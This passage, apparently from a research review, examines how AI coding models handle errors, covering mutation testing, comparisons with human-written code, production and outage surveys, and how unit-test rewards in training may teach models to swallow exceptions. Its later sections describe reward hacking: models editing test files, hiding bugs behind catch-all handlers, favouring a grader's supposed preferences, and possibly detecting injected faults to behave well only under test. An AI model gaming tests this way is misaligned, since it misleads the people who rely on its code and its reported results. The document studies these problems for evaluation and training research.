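Hamidi and colleagues conclude that tests which kill mutants don't reliably catch models' faults, and suggest that models make different kinds of mistakes from people. The first conclusion fits their data, but the experiment doesn't establish the second. They kept only faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests triggered, and then only the hardest one for each task and model. This filter would produce low detection rates for anybody's mistakes, and they didn't apply it to human-written faults for comparison. They also didn't separate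 faults in failure paths from other faults.

The SWE-bench studies suggest the opposite. Tests written to kill mutants of the reference patches rejected many real agent patches. In the study by Li and colleagues, tests based on model-written variants rejected 317 such patches and tests based on fixed operators rejected 38, with some overlap. The model-written variants may be more realistic, but they also survived in many more tasks and so led to more tests.

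Another option is to replace mutants with real mistakes. For *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for 619 tasks, about two thirds of them wrong according to the official tests. They had 12 combinations of model and agent write their own tests. The best combination, which used GPT-5.6-sol, rejected 89% of the wrong patches on average but accepted only 50% of the correct ones. It reproduced the bug and judged every patch correctly in 9.2% of tasks.

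In one of these tasks, a test required the web server Caddy to report an error if a certain setting was empty. The issue did not mention that case, and the test rejected a patch that the official tests accepted. Here too, the results don't isolate failure paths. A patch counts as correct if it passes the official tests. If those tests never make a call fail, a new test that rightly rejects a bad handler would be penalized. Lu and colleagues excluded tasks whose tests seemed weak, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

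The most realistic mutation operators for handlers would come from mistakes that models are known to make. Emptying a handler and returning a default value both resemble patterns that *AIRA* counted in agents' files. Several of the crash failures involved no handler, so they need other operators, such as swapping two writes or deleting the `BEGIN` that opens a transaction. Another operator could create a new idempotency key for each retry. To kill these last three mutants, a test would need to simulate a crash for the first two and a lost reply for the third.

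### Equivalent mutants and cost

No program can identify every equivalent mutant, so the doubtful ones require judgement. *SWE-ABS* used a majority vote of three language models. The judgement is harder for error handlers because it can depend on which exceptions a library raises. If the mail library only ever raises `OSError`, widening the handler around it to `Exception` doesn't change the program's behaviour.

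Log messages are another difficulty. Li and colleagues discarded variants that changed only a log message, which is reasonable for most code. But if a handler only writes to a log, that message may be the operator's only sign of trouble. Deleting it produces a real fault if the failure specification requires an alert, and an equivalent mutant otherwise.

Li and colleagues also discarded runs that timed out, since a slow test environment can cause a timeout. But a mutant with no retry limit will time out whenever a test makes the call fail every time, and that timeout shows that the test has exposed the missing limit. Testers scoring handlers should count it as a kill, provided the original program finishes well within the time limit.

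Mutation testing requires running the relevant tests once for each mutant. A coverage report reduces the number of runs, because mutants on lines that no test runs are certain to survive and can be skipped. Fault injection adds runs, but a handler mutant needs only the faults that reach its handler. Using models to write mutants and tests also costs money. *SWE-ABS* reports a cost of $4.98 for each task in which it exposed a wrong patch, or about $1,250 for all 251. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* describes a repair agent that uses mutants to tighten its tests as it works. With GPT-5-mini, the agent cost $0.84 per task, including about eight cents (9.5%) for writing the mutants. These figures don't include people's time, such as the manual review of all 500 tasks for *SWE-ABS*.

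### An experiment on benchmark handlers

The closest measurement of handler mutants comes from Shi and colleagues, who emptied `catch` blocks to check tests written by models. An experiment on SWE-bench Verified could do the same for a benchmark's own tests, and also record whether they reached each handler:

1. Select the tasks whose reference patch changes a function containing an error handler, a `raise` statement or a guard clause.
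2. Apply the five handler operators to those functions, and make the same number of mutants on their normal paths.
3. Run the benchmark's tests on every mutant, and record whether any test ran the changed line.
4. For each survivor, inject a fault that reaches the changed line. Compare the results and stored data with those of the reference patch under the same fault.
5. Where they differ, write a test if the issue or a universal duty settles which behaviour is right. Run these tests on patches that agents have already submitted.

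Using the same functions for both groups of mutants keeps handlers from scoring badly just because they tend to occur in complicated code. Any difference in the fourth step proves that the mutant is not equivalent. The fifth step would give the share of accepted patches that demonstrably mishandle a failure, a figure the existing studies lack.

If the tests killed 70% of the normal-path mutants but only 50% of the handler mutants, about 90 independent mutants in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Mutants in the same function are not independent, because one test that triggers a handler may kill all of them, so the experiment would need more mutants, spread over many tasks. Similar scores for the two groups would suggest that the benchmark's tests are no weaker on the handlers in its reference patches than on the surrounding code.

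## Comparing models with each other and with human programmers

Injecting a fault into a program or crashing it shows how one solution handles that failure. To compare how well models handle failures, an evaluator has to combine many such results into a rate for each model, and the way they are combined can affect the ranking.

### Working code and all attempts

Evaluators usually score failure handling only in solutions that work when nothing goes wrong. Otherwise, a function that crashes on every call would pass a test that checks whether customers are charged twice. This restriction favours a model that solves only easy tasks. In the invented example below, two models each make 50 attempts at easy tasks and 50 at hard ones.

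| Tasks | Model | Working solutions | Of these, mishandle a failure | Share of working solutions | Attempts that work and handle failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | A | 50 | 5 | 10% | 90% |
| Simple | B | 40 | 6 | 15% | 68% |
| Hard | A | 40 | 20 | 50% | 40% |
| Hard | B | 10 | 6 | 60% | 8% |
| All | A | 90 | 25 | 28% | 65% |
| All | B | 50 | 12 | 24% | 38% |

Model B handles failures worse than model A on both simple and hard tasks, but it looks safer overall (24% of its working code mishandles failures, against 28% for model A) because 80% of its working code comes from the simple tasks, compared with 56% of model A's. The last column corrects this impression by showing the chance that a user who asks once gets code that works and also copes with a failure. But that chance depends heavily on how often a model writes working code, so a model with mediocre error handling could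 still come first. An evaluator should report both the chance and the share of working code that mishandles failures, and give each task the same weight for both models. With equal weight on simple and hard tasks, model A mishandles failures in 30% of its working code and model B in 37.5%.

In the crash study, counting broken code as a failure halved the local models' gain from prompts that asked for crash safety.

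### Fault types, repeated attempts and prompts

An overall rate also depends on the mix of faults the tester chose. Suppose model A handles 90% of refused connections and 20% of lost replies, while model B handles 70% and 60%. In a test with nine refused connections for every lost reply, A scores 83% and B scores 69%. With equal numbers of each, A scores 55% and B scores 65%. If the tester reports a separate rate for each fault type, readers can weight the rates by how often those faults happen in their own systems.

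Several attempts at one task tend to contain the same mistake, so they are not independent evidence. With 20 tasks and ten attempts at each, a failure rate of 40% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points if all 200 attempts are independent, but about 21 points if every attempt at a task gives the same result. Resampling whole tasks takes account of this. The evaluator draws 20 tasks at random from the 20, allowing repeats, keeps all the attempts at each one, and recalculates the gap between the models. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval:

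```python
import random

def interval(tasks, rounds=10_000):
    gaps = []
    for _ in range(rounds):
        drawn = random.choices(tasks, k=len(tasks))
        a = [result for task in drawn for result in task["A"]]
        b = [result for task in drawn for result in task["B"]]
        gaps.append(sum(a) / len(a) - sum(b) / len(b))
    gaps.sort()
    return gaps[int(0.025 * rounds)], gaps[int(0.975 * rounds)]
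```

For each task, each model has a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every attempt that worked and handled the fault. Both models' results for a task stay together because a hard task lowers both scores. Intervals can be much wider when they allow for differences between tasks. In the crash study, the interval for the 39% unsafe rate was 29% to 49%, whereas treating the 2,049 working solutions as independent would give about 37% to 41%.

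A comparison should put results from plain prompts and results from prompts that ask for failure handling in separate columns. It should also separate results produced with different tools or time limits. An agent that can run and revise its code has an advantage over a model that answers once, so if a comparison mixes the two, readers can't tell whether a difference comes from the model or its working conditions.

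### Fuzz testing ten Linux programs

Comparisons with people need the same care. Some evidence suggests that models do worse, including *AIRA*'s matched comparison and the sanitizer results for C++ programs. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) found the opposite. In that study, coding agents rewrote ten Linux command-line programs (cat, dash, dc, grep, less, make, ptx, strings, tac and tnftp), and the rewrites were compared with the existing versions in public repositories, which range from about 1,000 to 17,500 lines of code.

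The agents ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8 in charge and cheaper models doing simple jobs. The work had five stages:

1. An agent turns the program's manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests.
2. It designs the program, and a second agent criticises the design until it has no more objections.
3. Agents write the program in C, one feature at a time, until the tests pass.
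4. A fresh agent audits the program against the manual.
5. Another fresh agent looks for security defects. Repairs and audits continue until it finds none of high or medium severity, or until the 20th audit.

The agents could not read or run the existing programs, though their training data may have included the source code. They also had standing instructions to check input and follow published rules for secure C code, so the study measured how they behaved when given those instructions.

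The researchers fuzz-tested the programs with 4,280 random inputs, about 12 GB in total. They also fuzz-tested them with AFL++, a tool that alters sample inputs and keeps the variants that reach new parts of the code. A program failed if it crashed or hung. Inputs that triggered the same bug counted as one failure.

| Distinct failures | Repository versions | AI versions |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 15 | 2 |
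| Hangs | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 5 |
| Total without causes common to both | 15 | 1 |

The AI-generated code hung three times and the repository versions four times. Shafique and colleagues describe the AI-generated code as more likely to hang, but hangs only make up a larger share of its failures (three of five). Four of those five failures had the same cause as a failure in the repository version, and three of the four came from libraries that both versions used. The fifth came from a slow algorithm in ptx, which builds an index of the words in a text. The AI version took more than ten minutes to process a 2.6 MB file with no line breaks.

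Some of the bugs were in code that handles failures. In the repository version of tnftp, a file-transfer program, users could record a series of commands as a macro. If one command was invalid, the program didn't restore the macro's arguments, and the next command could crash it. The AI version of the dash shell had a similar fault at first. After certain syntax errors, it skipped the code that should have reset its parser and kept processing the same bad input forever. A security audit caught this before the fuzz testing began, so the low failure count reflects the whole workflow. The study did not test what the same model would have written from a plain prompt.

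The AI version had fewer failures than the repository version in five of the ten programs and the same number in the other five. If neither kind of code were more reliable, all five differences would favor the same kind about 6% of the time. The ten programs are therefore fairly good evidence of a difference in these conditions, but the ratio of 19 to five is imprecise, especially because tnftp alone accounts for seven of the 19.

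A program can also avoid crashes by doing less. The AI version of tnftp avoided one crash because it discards accented letters and other non-ASCII characters typed at its prompt, which the repository version accepts. The AI version of make, a program that builds software from source code, passed all its own tests and more than 20 audits when it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers found the missing features by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, and adding them took about another week. Fuzzing it before then would have meant comparing an incomplete program with a finished one.

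The tests covered bad input but not full disks or lost replies, and a program could pass with a wrong answer as long as it didn't crash. The study is therefore good evidence that supervised agents can write programs that withstand malformed input at least as well as long-established ones, but it doesn't show how those programs respond when a call fails.

### AI-generated C++ in production

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) follows code after developers have submitted it. The researchers, who work at Google, analysed 3.52 million code changes from April 2025 to April 2026 at a large company they do not name. The company's tools recorded which characters came from AI as developers worked, so the researchers did not have to guess who had written what. The table compares AI-generated and human-written C++.

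| Measure | AI rate divided by human rate |
|---|---|
| Review comments that block a change until someone resolves them | 1.92 |
| Build failures | about 1.3 |
| Sanitizer findings | about 1.3 |
| Static warnings about correctness and safety | 0.94 |
| Reverts | about 0.9 |

A revert undoes a change that has already entered the codebase. AI-generated changes therefore caused more problems than human-written ones before release, but developers reverted fewer of them afterwards.

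The ratios for build failures and reverts do not adjust for the size of the change. The median AI-generated change affected 89 lines, compared with 33 for human-written ones, and a longer change has more chances to break a build. Size could therefore explain some or all of the 1.3 ratio for build failures. The lower revert rate is more impressive given the larger changes, but AI-generated changes also contained a higher proportion of new code, which may have had few users at first, and that could have kept reverts down.

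Reviewers also raised nearly twice as many blocking comments on AI-generated changes. The revert rate covers only code merged after that extra scrutiny, so it can't show how the code would have done with a lighter review.

Revert rates miss some bad changes. Developers revert a change when they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide that undoing it is the best remedy. They may instead fix the code or switch off the feature, and neither counts as a revert. A high revert rate is a reasonable sign that bad changes are getting through, but a low one is weaker evidence of quality, particularly for error handlers, which may not run for months.

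Suppose people and models each submit 100,000 changes, and developers revert 1,000 from each group because of ordinary bugs. Another 500 of the human changes and 1,000 of the models' changes each contain a faulty error handler, which runs only when a particular error occurs, once every two years on average. In the first month, about 4% of those errors will have occurred, exposing 20 faulty handlers in the human code and 40 in the models' code. Even if developers revert all of these, the total is 1,020 reverts for people and 1,040 for models. The models wrote twice as many faulty handlers, but their revert rate is only 2% higher.

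Two of the 2025 outages had this kind of delay. Google's faulty check was in production for two weeks before a policy with blank fields triggered it, and one of Cloudflare's bugs had been in its code for many years.

Tran and colleagues conclude that the burden of AI-generated code lies in maintenance and computing resources rather than in acute breakages. Their data support this for problems that appear soon after release. They had no incident records, and none of their published warning categories is specific to error handling, so the study can't show whether models write worse error handlers than people do.

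### Why a collection of failures gives no failure rate

Other researchers start from code that has already failed. The largest such analysis, *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), used GPT-4.1-mini to sort 86,726 failed programs by the cause of the failure. Seven models had written the programs in C++, Java, C and Rust as solutions to 1,651 programming-contest problems; 52,669 did not compile and 34,057 stopped with an error while running. On a sample that people had also labelled, GPT-4.1-mini gave exactly the same labels in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and kind of error.

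The collection shows which mistakes are common among failing programs. With a plain prompt, 46% to 60% of the runtime errors in C++, Java and C came from reading or writing outside an array or other data structure. But the collection contains only programs that failed, so it can't show how often models' code fails.

Dividing the 86,726 failures by the 396,240 solutions in the original dataset gives 22%, but this is not a failure rate either, because the two numbers cover different sets of programs. Nogueira and colleagues left out the half of that dataset that used a different prompt, and added programs from a seventh model and from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

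Comparing shares of failures can also make a good model look bad. Mismatched types accounted for 29% of the C++ compilation errors by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 19% of those by DeepSeek-Coder-V2. But gpt-oss-120b made 30 such errors, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2 made 198. The share for gpt-oss-120b is higher only because it made so few other compilation errors.

The selection also distorts comparisons between languages. Numbers that grew too large caused 44% of the runtime errors in Rust but no more than about 5% in the other languages. Rust's debug mode stops the program when this happens, while programs in the other languages usually continue with a wrong number. The researchers excluded programs that gave wrong answers without a runtime error, so the same mistake is counted in Rust but often left out in C.

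It includes no human code, and contest tests usually supply valid input, so most of these errors probably occurred on the normal path. DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), from Columbia University, has the same basic limit. It groups hundreds of failures from more than 15 applications into nine patterns. These may help a reviewer decide what to look for, but they don't show how often agents fail.

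### Claims that AI-written code causes outages

In a survey of 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026, 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported the result in October 2026 on the software-management site LeadDev.

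Undo, a debugging company, published the survey, which the research firm Coleman Parkes ran on its behalf, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Undo makes tools that record a program as it runs so that engineers can replay a failure (Deslandes, 2026, *AI ate the easy bugs. Undo’s CTO isn’t worried*). On its website, Undo also offers to give coding agents the information they need to find a bug's cause. The company therefore benefits if customers believe that AI-written code is hard to debug. That is a reason to look closely at what the 81% measures, though it doesn't make the survey wrong.

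The main problem is that a high figure would be likely even if AI-written code were no worse than other code. Suppose AI writes half of a company's new code and that half is as reliable as the rest. Each incident caused by new code then has a 50% chance of involving AI-written code. If the company has three such incidents in six months, the chance that at least one involves AI-written code is 87.5%. A survey of such companies would give a figure above 81%. Stokel-Walker gives no matching figure for incidents linked to human-written code.

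The answers are also leaders' impressions, not records of incidents. "Linked to" could mean that a model wrote the faulty line, that an engineer used a model while writing it, or that the team was shipping code too quickly to review it. 93% of the respondents said an AI hallucination had led someone to misdiagnose an issue. If wrong diagnoses are that common, some of the incidents linked to AI may have had another cause.

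Small changes in wording can produce very different survey results. Qodo, which sells code review tools, commissioned a survey of 500 American engineers and engineering leaders in March 2026. According to *Developers Trust AI Code. They Also Don't Trust It. Both Are True*, 89% reported at least one AI-related production incident, but only one in four reported a full outage caused by AI-generated code.

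New Relic, which sells software for monitoring systems in production, surveyed 200 leaders for *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026). Of these, 78% reported more incidents from AI-generated code, although most rated it above human code at review. Models may write code that looks good but fails under conditions a reviewer doesn't consider, such as a lost reply, which would explain both findings. But the survey did not match any reviewed change to a later failure, as paddo (2026) points out in *The Rollback Is the Product*.

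Incidents may also increase just because there is more code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes another LeadDev survey, sponsored by the code-review company CodeRabbit. Half of the respondents said each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests than before adopting AI tools. If a company merges 25% more changes and each is as likely to fail as before, it will have 25% more incidents.

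Automatic records don't rely on people's memories, but they can't be used to compare AI-written with human-written code unless they distinguish the two. O'Reilly reports that the company CircleCI analysed 28 million automated build-and-test runs and found that the success rate had fallen to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. The overall rate doesn't show whether AI-written changes failed more often than others, or whether all changes failed more often as their number grew.

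Better evidence would combine the authorship records that Tran and colleagues used with a company's incident reports. For each incident, investigators would identify the faulty lines and look up who or what wrote them. A missing handler has no author to look up, so they would assign it to whoever or whatever wrote the call that failed. For AI-written and human-written code separately, they would divide the number of incidents by the amount of code in use and the time it had been running, then compare the rates for code of similar age in similar systems.

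### Which models the evidence covers

All the code and survey answers in these comparisons predate the strongest public models of early December 2026, which include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

| Source | Models |
|---|---|
| Shafique and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, with cheaper models for simple jobs |
| Tran and colleagues | An undisclosed mix, used between April 2025 and April 2026 |
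| Nogueira and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and three Qwen2.5 models |
| The surveys by Undo, Qodo and New Relic | Whatever the respondents' companies had used by mid-2026 |

Claude Opus 4.8 is the closest to the current models, though Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The seven models in the failing-sample analysis are much older, and their results differed widely. With the plain prompt, gpt-oss-120b, the newest of them, made 102 C++ compilation errors, while Qwen2.5 14B made 2,486.

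Newer models don't necessarily match human programmers in every respect. In the production study, the company changed its models several times during the year, but AI-generated changes continued to break builds more often than human ones. The way developers used AI and the share of code it wrote also changed over that period, so the persistent gap alone can't show whether the models improved. The yearly average also can't show how any one of those models performed, let alone how a current one handles a failed call.

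## What unit-test rewards teach models about errors

Reinforcement learning is one suspected cause of the bad error handlers that models write. In this stage of training, a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to write what scored well. For coding tasks, the score is often a unit-test reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal teaching version that saves the model's code next to a test file, runs the tests, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any test fails or the run takes more than three seconds. Real training can be just as strict. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained an open Nvidia model on software tasks and rewarded an attempt only if every hidden test passed.

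People often confuse two complaints about unit-test rewards. The first is that training does nothing to improve error handlers that no test reaches, because good and bad ones earn the same reward. The second is that training makes handlers worse, because code that swallows an error and carries on sometimes passes tests that code raising the error fails.

### How GRPO turns test results into training

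Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, scores attempts against each other:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same task, often eight.
2. The tests give each attempt a reward.
3. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

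Suppose two of the eight attempts handle a lost reply properly and six would charge the customer twice. If the tests never simulate a lost reply and all eight attempts pass, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the difference. It also learns nothing from the difference if some attempts fail for an unrelated reason, because all the passing attempts get the same advantage however they handle a lost reply.

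*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It defines a silent fork as a point where some of an agent's possible next steps are better than others, but all lead to the same test result. On average, a reward based only on that result contributes nothing to training at such a point. Error handlers could still change by chance, or because models that get better at coding in general also write better handlers, but the reward doesn't favour good handlers over bad ones.

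The perverse incentive needs a test that triggers an error by accident. This function adds up the amounts in a list of orders, each written as an order number, a comma and an amount:

```python
def total(lines):
    amount = 0
    for line in lines:
        try:
            amount += float(line.split(",")[1])
        except Exception:
            pass
    return amount
```

Suppose the test's list ends with a blank line, which has no amount and so causes an `IndexError`. The handler swallows the error, the total is still right and the test passes. But the function would also skip an order whose amount contained a typing mistake, and return a total that was too low. A group of eight attempts might look like this:

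| Attempts | Treatment of the blank line | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Check for blank lines and skip them | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | Swallow every error, as above | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | Raise the error | 0 | -1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two failing attempts do have a bug, so rejecting them is correct, but hiding the bug gets the same reward as fixing it. If none of the attempts had checked for blank lines, and two had swallowed the error while six raised it, the two would get +1.73 and the six -0.58. The incentive to hide a bug is therefore strongest on tasks where the model seldom finds the proper fix.

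Mehta and Chen's version of the method does not divide by the standard deviation. The advantages in the table would then be +0.25 and -0.75, so their signs would not change. This version also drops groups in which every attempt earns the same reward.

Swallowing an error helps code pass a test only if the result is still right without the failed step. A function that returns 0 after an error will fail a test that expects 12. A second test of `total`, with a misspelt amount and an expected `ValueError`, would fail if the function swallowed the error. Without such a test, adding the handler can sometimes earn the model a reward and seldom loses it one, because correct code rarely raises an error in a test where everything works.

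### Observations and conjectures

The best-known complaint comes from Andrej Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI. In an October post on X, he wrote that he didn't know what AI companies were doing to models during reinforcement learning, but that the models were "mortally terrified of exceptions", however unlikely. He jokingly asked readers to sign a petition for "improved rewards in cases of exceptions".

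Karpathy also posted an absurdly cautious function for dividing two numbers, which some readers took for ordinary model output. In a Hacker News discussion, reproduced on a site called frontpage, he explained that the code was a joke exaggerating the point, so it isn't evidence of how models normally write.

Several programmers in the discussion described a less extreme version from their own work, in which models caught errors and returned default or made-up values. Some had written standing instructions against this, with limited success. One programmer blamed Claude models and had never seen the problem with GPT-5. If that is right, the habit depends on how a company trains its models and is not an inevitable result of reinforcement learning, but the evidence is one person's recollection of models from 2025.

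A user called comex described the perverse incentive in the same discussion. Swallowing an exception sometimes keeps a nearly correct program from failing, and it rarely harms a correct one. Comex called this "pure speculation" and suggested a second possible cause, that models learn from a lot of code by beginners, who also like to ignore errors.

*Beware LLMs’ pathological guardrailing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument with more confidence. In its example, a function reads a number from a database and, if the query fails, logs a warning and returns 0. A caller can't tell a real zero from a lost connection, which would be serious if the number were a price. The post attributes this pattern to reinforcement learning that punishes crashes and failed tests, and calls it almost universal, but gives no counts. Also, returning 0 after a failed query would pass a test only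 if the test didn't check the number or happened to expect zero.

*AIRA* calls this idea the "Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis". Parris suggests that a crash earns a model a worse score than a wrong or degraded result, so training favours code that appears to work. Under the hypothesis, this pressure comes mainly from human raters, who compare a model's answers in another common form of training, and only partly from automatic checks. AIRA's finding that agents' files contain more patterns of hidden failure fits the hypothesis, but Parris ran no training experiment.

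None of these writers compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, and imitation alone could explain what they saw. People were writing empty handlers long before language models existed, as the 2014 outage study documents, and a model trained to predict human code will reproduce some of them. The explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different changes during training:

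| Explanation | What should happen to silent failures |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human code | Already common before reinforcement learning |
| Raters' preferences | Increase during training on human ratings |
| Perverse incentive | Increase during training on unit tests, mostly on tasks with weak tests |
| Neglect | Stay about as common during training on unit tests |

Telling them apart would require testing one model at each stage of its training, using the same tasks and injected faults. The result should be a rate per error handler or per fault, not per file.

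### The closest before-and-after measurement

No published study seems to have measured how often a model swallows exceptions before and after reinforcement learning. The closest is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI. It examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training.

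The researchers tested whether the model did what it believed would be rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its attempts. They trained two copies of each saved version of the model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred `try`-`except` blocks with fallbacks, while another authority, such as users, preferred code that stops at the first problem. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the first copy then wrote more `try`-`except` blocks than the second, the model was following the grader's supposed preference. The researchers repeated the test with two harmless style choices, which quotation marks to use and how to build a list.

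Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, on average across the three features and 14 sets of coding tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks. It was smaller on the other two, one of which used exercises from the Aider coding benchmark, and the evidence there was mixed. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and company leaders, the results changed little during training.

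This supports one part of the perverse-incentive argument. If a model already believes that graders punish crashes, further reinforcement learning may make it more likely to act on that belief. But the researchers planted the beliefs, so the difference between two altered copies doesn't show whether o3 wrote more fallbacks at the end of its ordinary training than at the start. The result also comes from a single training run.

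On one set of tasks in the study, Kimi K2.5 almost never used the defensive style, which is a small counterexample to the claim that the habit is almost universal.

It also describes a more extreme result of unit-test rewards. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks, rewarding them for passing the tests without checking how they did it. Both learned to edit the test files. Unit-test rewards can therefore teach a model to hide a problem, at least when it can change the tests.

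### Training on weak and strong tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on weak rewards. In July 2026, Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small coding model, on 250 tasks from the MBPP benchmark, using GRPO with groups of eight. Rewards for half the copies came from MBPP's own tests, about three per task, and rewards for the other half came from about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Each half had five training runs of 400 steps, and everything else was the same. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the question and the criterion for an answer before seeing the results.

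The weak tests rewarded a lot of wrong code. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded attempts that failed the stronger tests and found that 47.6% were definitely wrong (95% confidence interval 36% to 61%). Most of the rest failed for another reason, such as a faulty extra test or a time limit. The share found definitely wrong was 68.8% under the audit's first rules and fell as Zhang excluded more of these cases.

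In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing attempt, every passing attempt failed the stronger tests, so all the positive advantage in those groups went to suspect code. When both sound and wrong programs in a group passed, they earned the same reward, as in the `total` example.

Yet the wrong rewards did little measurable harm. On 292 tasks that the models had not trained on, the copies trained with strong tests passed 0.20 percentage points more often than the others (90% interval: -0.42 to +0.74). The upper limit was well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable difference. Both groups improved on the original model, so failed training does not explain the small gap.

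According to Zhang, training selected mistakes the model already made and did not teach it new ones. The share of rewarded attempts that failed the stronger tests stayed flat during training, and untrained copies of the model produced most of the same wrong outputs. Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, gave broadly similar results. Training may have done some harm on new tasks whose own tests were weak, where the gap was 1.6 points, but a handful of tasks accounted for most of that gap and the other models did not clearly show it.

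The experiment is evidence against the general claim that weak tests ruin a model's code. It is only partly relevant to error handling, because the extra tests added inputs but did not make any operation fail. MBPP's functions rarely call a service or write to a disk, so neither half of the experiment rewarded most failure paths. Zhang also scored the finished models with the same kind of generated tests, so the scores would not have shown whether a model in one half had learned to swallow database errors.

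The models were also small and the training short. A larger model may find more ways to pass a weak test, or benefit more from a strong one. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B, which is about 20 times the size, on programming-contest problems. It scored 65.4% on the LiveCodeBench benchmark when trained with the existing tests and 67.8% when trained with a stronger set. Those tests were contest inputs too, so neither study shows what rewards for handling failures would do.

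Before training the model, Zhang sampled 16 attempts at each task and calculated what share of the passing ones failed the stronger tests. That share predicted well which tasks would later reward suspect code (a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 is perfect). A developer could easily do the same with injected faults to find the tasks that reward bad handlers before spending anything on training.

### Adding injected faults to the reward

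To reward error handling, a developer can rerun each attempt with faults injected and check both what it returns and what it stores. Suppose eight attempts at `place_order` all pass the ordinary tests. Four are the naive version, two wrap it in a `try` block and always return "confirmed", and two are the repaired version. The reward could be the share of the nine fault scenarios in which an attempt meets the specification. In the last column, the reward also drops by a ninth for each false success, where the function returns "confirmed" but there is no order row.

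| Version | Scenarios met | Advantage, ordinary tests | Advantage, fault scenarios | Advantage, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (4 attempts) | 2 of 9 | 0 | -0.70 | -0.23 |
| Always "confirmed" (2) | 3 of 9 | 0 | -0.30 | -1.15 |
| Repaired (2) | 8 of 9 | 0 | +1.71 | +1.61 |

The fault scenarios alone favour the repaired version. But they also rank the version that always confirms above the naive one, which at least reports its errors, and adding the penalty reverses the order of those two.

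An all-or-nothing reward would not work here because even the repaired version fails one scenario. All eight attempts would earn zero, and the model would learn nothing. The problem gets worse quickly as the number of handlers increases. If a task needs six handlers and the model gets each one right half the time, one attempt in 64 gets all six right. A group of eight attempts then has a 12% chance of containing both a success and a failure.

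Luo and colleagues had this problem when they tried to stop a small coding agent from doing needless checks, such as rerunning a test that had already passed. They rewarded the agent only if it solved the task without any needless steps. On tasks that didn't state how much checking to do, 71% of groups had identical rewards within the group, and the agent behaved no better after 12 rounds.

Training on single decisions worked better. The researchers found the first needless step in a successful run, paired it with a better step from the same point, and trained the model to prefer the better one. The share of runs with needless or missing checks fell from 70.3% to 58.9%, compared with 67.7% when they placed the pairs at random points. A developer could adapt this to error handling by having a model write several `except` blocks for the same function, injecting the fault that triggers them,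 and pairing a block that handles it well with one that handles it badly. Nobody seems to have tested this on error handlers.

A model can game a fault-injection test by recognising the injected faults. The injector shown earlier replaces the gateway with an object of the class `Faulty`, so generated code could check the object's class and behave well only during the test. Interrupting the network from outside the program would leave less to detect. Mehta and Chen ran the final tests in a fresh copy of the environment, which also prevents a model from benefiting by editing the test files it can see.

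Training has to handle real breakdowns in the test environment separately, or the model will earn or lose rewards for faults that nobody intended. *Code-A1* (2026), which trains a code-writing model against a test-writing one, retries when its test environment stops responding. If retrying fails, it gives all the affected attempts a reward of zero, so that the breakdown doesn't change the model.

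### Hidden fault types and honest errors

A model trained on one set of faults may learn responses that work only for those faults. For example, if every training fault is a refused connection, payment code that retries with a new idempotency key each time would earn full reward, even though it would charge the customer twice if the first payment succeeded but the reply was lost. Evaluating the model on fault types kept out of training would expose this.

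Once developers choose training settings by how well models do on the hidden types, those types are no longer hidden, so they need replacing from time to time. Højmark and colleagues' results also suggest that a model trying to work out what its grader wants may handle failures well only in tasks that look like tests. Some of the evaluation should therefore use ordinary projects, with the faults injected after the model has finished.

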